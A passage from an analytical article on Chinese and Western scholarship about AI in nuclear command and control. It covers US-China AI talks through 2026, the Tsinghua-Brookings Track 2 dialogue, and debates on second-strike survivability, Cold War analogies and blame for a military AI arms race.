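The paper ends by calling for talks between the Chinese and American governments. It suggests that one subject could be a mutual understanding that neither will hand command and control of its nuclear weapons to AI. It adds that worsening relations make it hard for either side to believe the other's promises.

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima that November and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The White House used the same words in its summary of the meeting.

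This statement covers less than the paper proposed. Nuclear command and control also includes the sensors that warn of an attack and the networks that carry orders. If a program raised a false alarm and a president ordered a launch because of it, a human would still have made the decision. In an essay published in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, calls a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and says that AI may have benefits there. He wants China and the United States to examine each step in deploying and using nuclear weapons, and then agree on where to limit AI. He also wants them to ask Britain, France and Russia to accept the principle of human control.

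Official talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to open a new government dialogue. It had not begun by the end of August, as Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson as saying that the first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. Two days after that announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the governments had set the next round for November and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel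 or what would follow an alert. On November 24, the caption to Abiri's commentary for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), still listed the next round for November. No announcement that it took place is easy to find.

These talks may have little to do with nuclear command. In May the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they were meant to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. Fudan University observes that this shifts attention away from military competition between the two states.

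AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that Trump and Xi, who met in Shenzhen in November, agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. On its face, this goes well beyond nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Even an officer who approves hundreds of computer-generated targets a day is "involved" in each decision. The CISS glossary suggests a stricter standard, under which a human confirms the target, the aim and the strike, though it describes "meaningful human control" as a term used by scholars, with no official military status.

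### The Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue

Scholars had been discussing these questions for years before the governments did. CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, began their Track 2 dialogue on AI and international security in October 2019. Xiao and colleagues count 14 rounds by June 2026, along with research reports from each side and three reports on terminology. Shared terminology matters because officials who promise "human control" in two languages may mean different things. Sun also sees the dialogue as a place to discuss which other strategic weapons a promise of human control might cover, before governments do.

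It is not known whether Chen took part. He was a natural candidate, as a deputy director of CISS who had run other Track 2 talks with Americans. But he is not among the five people who wrote the centre's June 2026 report, and it is hard to find a published list of participants that names him. There is also no evidence that he or the 2023 paper influenced the Lima statement or the agreements of 2026. In 2019 an American general had publicly ruled out giving AI control of nuclear launches, so the idea was already in circulation. Zhu and his co-authors may even have taken it from the Track 2 dialogue, which had begun two and a half years before they submitted their paper.

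## How have Chinese and Western scholars responded?

Other scholars sometimes cite Chen on AI but seldom argue with him. English-language surveys of Chinese thinking treat him as one of dozens of writers. The sharper disagreements come from writers who don't discuss his work but reach different conclusions about whether AI can expose a country's nuclear weapons, whether Cold War ideas apply to AI, and how much the United States is to blame.

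### Who cites Chen, and for what

Su and Yuan (2023), two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quote Chen and Zhu twice in their annotated bibliography, *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. In one passage, from a 2019 CISS report, Chen and Zhu write that even if AI only weakens the credibility of retaliation, without destroying the basis of nuclear deterrence, they expect either pressure to strike first or an arms race that pushes states to deploy unsafe AI.

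In their 2023 paper, Chen and Zhu take the second-strike argument from RAND. This is the clearest evidence that Chen himself accepted the argument, though the wording is joint work.

The other passage comes from the *People's Tribune* essay, in which Chen and Zhu expected talks on lethal autonomous weapons to produce a minimum limit and then a gradual build-up of "soft law", such as a voluntary code of conduct, rather than a binding treaty in one go. They thought such rules could answer ethical objections but would do little for strategic stability. They suggested it might be better for states to draw a red line early, before the arms race became fierce, so that humans kept control over life and death. The promise about nuclear command in the 2023 paper looks like such a line, but as an informal understanding it would also be the kind of soft law that Chen and Zhu expected to do little for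 stability.

Su and Yuan use the 2019 passage to illustrate the pessimistic side of a divided debate, but don't assess either passage. They conclude that Chinese experts are generally confident that strategic stability can last, because nuclear powers have applied AI only tentatively and take care to harden and hide their weapons. If so, Chen and Zhu were more pessimistic than many of their colleagues.

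Yuan (2026) returns to the 2019 report in *China and AI-Military Integration*, but only in a footnote that also cites another author. The footnote supports the claim that mistrust and uncertainty about intentions will drive an arms race in military AI. In 2025, Alex Lewis Richter, a student at Berkeley, wrote an article on AI in Chinese nuclear command for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. Richter cites a CISS text of September 2, 2019 on AI's threat to nuclear retaliation. The date and subject fit Chen and Zhu's report, but Richter doesn't name them.

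These footnotes help identify who wrote the anonymous English report that CISS posted in February 2020. Later scholars credit Chen and Zhu with a Chinese CISS report that has almost the same title and is also number 8 in its series, so the English text is almost certainly a version of theirs. Yuan dates the Chinese report to August 2018, but this cannot be right because Tsinghua only set up CISS that November. Su and Yuan give 2019.

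Of these writers, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai make the most use of Chen. They cite the 2023 paper for the worry about nuclear retaliation and as an example of the Cold War comparison they attack in their article. But they use the 2019 report for support, quoting its remark that in international security "uncertainty is the norm" and arguing that an uncertain technology is not necessarily a harmful one.

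Su and Yuan present the 2019 report as a warning, while Su and Jia present it as a reason to stay calm. Both readings are possible, because Chen and Zhu could believe that governments always face uncertainty and still expect this particular uncertainty to make a first strike more tempting.

None of these authors examines Chen's argument step by step, and there is no sign of a published exchange with him. Other citations probably exist, particularly in Chinese journals.

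### Can nuclear weapons still hide?

Jia and Wang make the strongest case against the second-strike argument, without mentioning Chen. Like the 2023 paper, they describe AI as a technology that improves other weapons. They conclude that this limits the danger, because software cannot give a drone more range or a sensor a signal that it never received. An attacker would have to find the nuclear weapons, destroy them and intercept any that escaped, and Jia and Wang see physical obstacles at every stage:

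- **Finding them.** AI can only process what sensors detect, and the defender can deceive the sensors. If a hypersonic weapon is too faint for American radars and infrared satellites to pick up, better software won't help.
- **Destroying them.** Drones with conventional warheads cannot break a hardened silo. They also lack the range to hunt down every launcher hidden in mountain tunnels deep inside a large country, and there are too few underwater drones to find every missile submarine.
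- **Intercepting them.** Drones would have the same problem of range if they tried to hit a missile just after launch, and could not intercept it later in flight. AI may help existing interceptors to recognise targets, but it doesn't make them much cheaper or more reliable.

The claim about submarines is the most doubtful. Richter reports a Chinese argument that cheap underwater drones could wait at the narrow passages submarines must use to reach their patrol areas. The attacker would then not need to search the whole ocean. China has more to fear from this than the United States, because it has only six missile submarines in service, while the United States has 14. A Chinese expert cited by Richter also says China's submarines perform worse than those of other nuclear powers.

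Even if Jia and Wang are right about the engineering, they don't answer Chen and Zhu's point about credibility. Jia and Wang argue that because retaliation remains possible, no great power has a reason to strike first or a need to launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before they land. They conclude that AI has no real effect on nuclear decisions. This follows only if leaders believe their weapons will survive. As noted in the RAND study, a tracking system can frighten a rival even if it doesn't work well.

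China's behaviour since 2020 suggests that it has less confidence in the survivability of its nuclear weapons than Jia and Wang assumed. They took its small arsenal, which they put at 290 warheads in 2019, as a sign that China was confident. By Singer's count, that arsenal had roughly doubled by 2026. Richter also reports an American defence department assessment that China is building sensors that would allow it to launch on warning. A government that was sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack would have less need for more warheads or for launch on warning. These developments don't show that AI is the cause, because American missile defences and accurate conventional missiles would give China similar reasons to worry.

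### Would more vulnerable armies keep the peace?

Jia and Wang also make the bolder claim that AI will make war between great powers less likely. They argue that a modern military depends on a limited number of command centres, airfields, radars and aircraft carriers, which swarms of cheap drones will make easier to destroy. Militaries will still need these targets because of the laws of physics. Small drones cannot replace a carrier, for example, and a powerful radar needs a large antenna. In a war, China and the United States could each quickly cripple the other's forces, and Jia and Wang think that knowing this will deter both.

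By contrast, the 2023 paper's theory suggests that forces that depend on a few important targets give an advantage to whichever side attacks first, as bombers parked in the open do. Jia and Wang dismiss the theory behind this objection in a footnote, saying that the balance between attack and defence helped to explain earlier wars but is out of date in the information age. They don't explain why striking first would no longer be an advantage.

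A better answer would be forces that can retaliate after losing their bases. Jia and Wang suggest that drone swarms might do this in the long term, because a swarm without a central commander could keep fighting after the rest of the military had collapsed. That would bring conventional deterrence closer to nuclear deterrence. But the swarm's remaining targets might include civilian infrastructure, and Jia and Wang acknowledge that attacking it could escalate the war.

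They concede another danger that brings them closer to Chen. An underwater drone sent to follow China's attack submarines could also follow the submarines that carry its nuclear missiles, so Beijing might read a conventional operation as an attack on its nuclear forces. A country that is falling behind in conventional weapons might also gamble on its nuclear ones.

### Is the Cold War the wrong guide?

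Su and Jia object to thinking about AI by analogy with nuclear weapons at all. They argue that the two technologies are alike mainly in how much each stood out in its own time, which has little to do with how either works. Laboratories developed nuclear technology in secret, and it has a few well-defined uses, whereas AI depends heavily on open research and can be part of almost any product.

The risks differ too. Nuclear inspectors know what they are looking for, such as uranium or plutonium, but may not know where it is. With AI, regulators and developers may not know what the danger will be. Su and Jia also see little resemblance between today's rivalry and the Cold War, when the two blocs hardly traded with each other. China and the United States depend on each other economically, and other countries and companies have more influence than they did then.

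Su and Jia think that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is itself harmful. If officials present AI as the new atomic bomb, falling behind sounds intolerable and open research looks like a security leak. Rules modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty could make this worse. Countries that remember how that treaty preserved the advantage of the existing nuclear powers might rush to build powerful AI before similar rules shut them out. Su and Jia prefer less frightening comparisons, including electricity, the internet and food safety regulation, for different purposes.

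Much of this does not contradict Chen's texts. The 2023 paper also distinguishes AI from nuclear weapons, and its discussion of Cold War arms control draws heavily on others, such as Gill. Su and Jia are therefore somewhat unfair to use it as an example of a simple analogy. The real disagreement is over policy. The 2023 paper ends with a call for talks between Beijing and Washington, while Su and Jia want a wider group of governments, companies and experts to make the rules.

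Su and Jia's argument is strongest against treating all AI as a weapon. It is weaker on nuclear command, where the concern doesn't depend on an analogy. A program that tracks missile launchers affects nuclear deterrence directly, and any agreement about it has to include the countries that own the missiles. Su and Jia themselves call the link between AI and nuclear retaliation a natural subject for concern. They also say that AI is hard to control because it has no scarce ingredient like uranium, but they note that large language models have made computing power a bottleneck. Governments therefore have something physical to monitor, at least for the largest systems.

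In "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability" (2026), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that AI's effect on stability may change as states gain experience with it. This matters for Chen and Zhu's 2019 report because its argument depends heavily on uncertainty. Officials who have seen a system fail in exercises may trust it less, and rivals may learn what it can and cannot do, in which case part of the danger would be temporary. But years without a visible failure could also make officials careless, and experience would not protect a missile launcher from a tracking system that had become good enough to find it.

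### Which country is to blame?

Ding and Jiang accept most of the dangers Chen describes but blame them mainly on the United States. They say it is using AI to preserve its military dominance and letting AI spread from conventional weapons into nuclear ones. They describe stealth drones that could drop sensors to track mobile missiles, and software that helps American missile defences pick out targets, both of which would weaken China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

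Ding and Jiang also doubt that keeping a human in charge of nuclear launches will be enough. A team at Carnegie Mellon University, working with the American military, has cut a decision process from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Officers under such time pressure may accept what the machine recommends. Ding and Jiang point to Israel's use of the Lavender system to select bombing targets in Gaza, where operators said they did little more than approve its output.

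The articles differ most on how each country's behaviour affects the other. The passage that Su and Yuan quote from the 2019 report doesn't single out any country. The 2023 paper criticises the United States, but it also describes a security dilemma in which each side reacts to the other. Ding and Jiang also describe a security dilemma, but they present China's new missiles and drones as a response that American policy has forced on China. Su and Jia criticise the United States too, though mainly for its export controls and for politicians who use Cold War language to win support for a harder line on China.

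Ding and Jiang judge the United States and China by different standards. They argue that AI in American nuclear command could cause a fatal mistake, but that better Chinese warning and command systems would give leaders more time and reduce misjudgement. American officials could say the same about their own systems. China is also looking for its rival's nuclear weapons. Yuan quotes research which found that China has placed sensors in the oceans and in space, with the eventual aim of tracking American submarines around the world.

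Ding and Jiang call for global rules and cooperation with the United States, but they also advise China to use AI to strengthen its forces and overcome its military disadvantage. They define an arms build-up as destabilising if it is likely to make a rival build more weapons. They don't explain why the United States would react to China's build-up any more calmly than China has reacted to America's.
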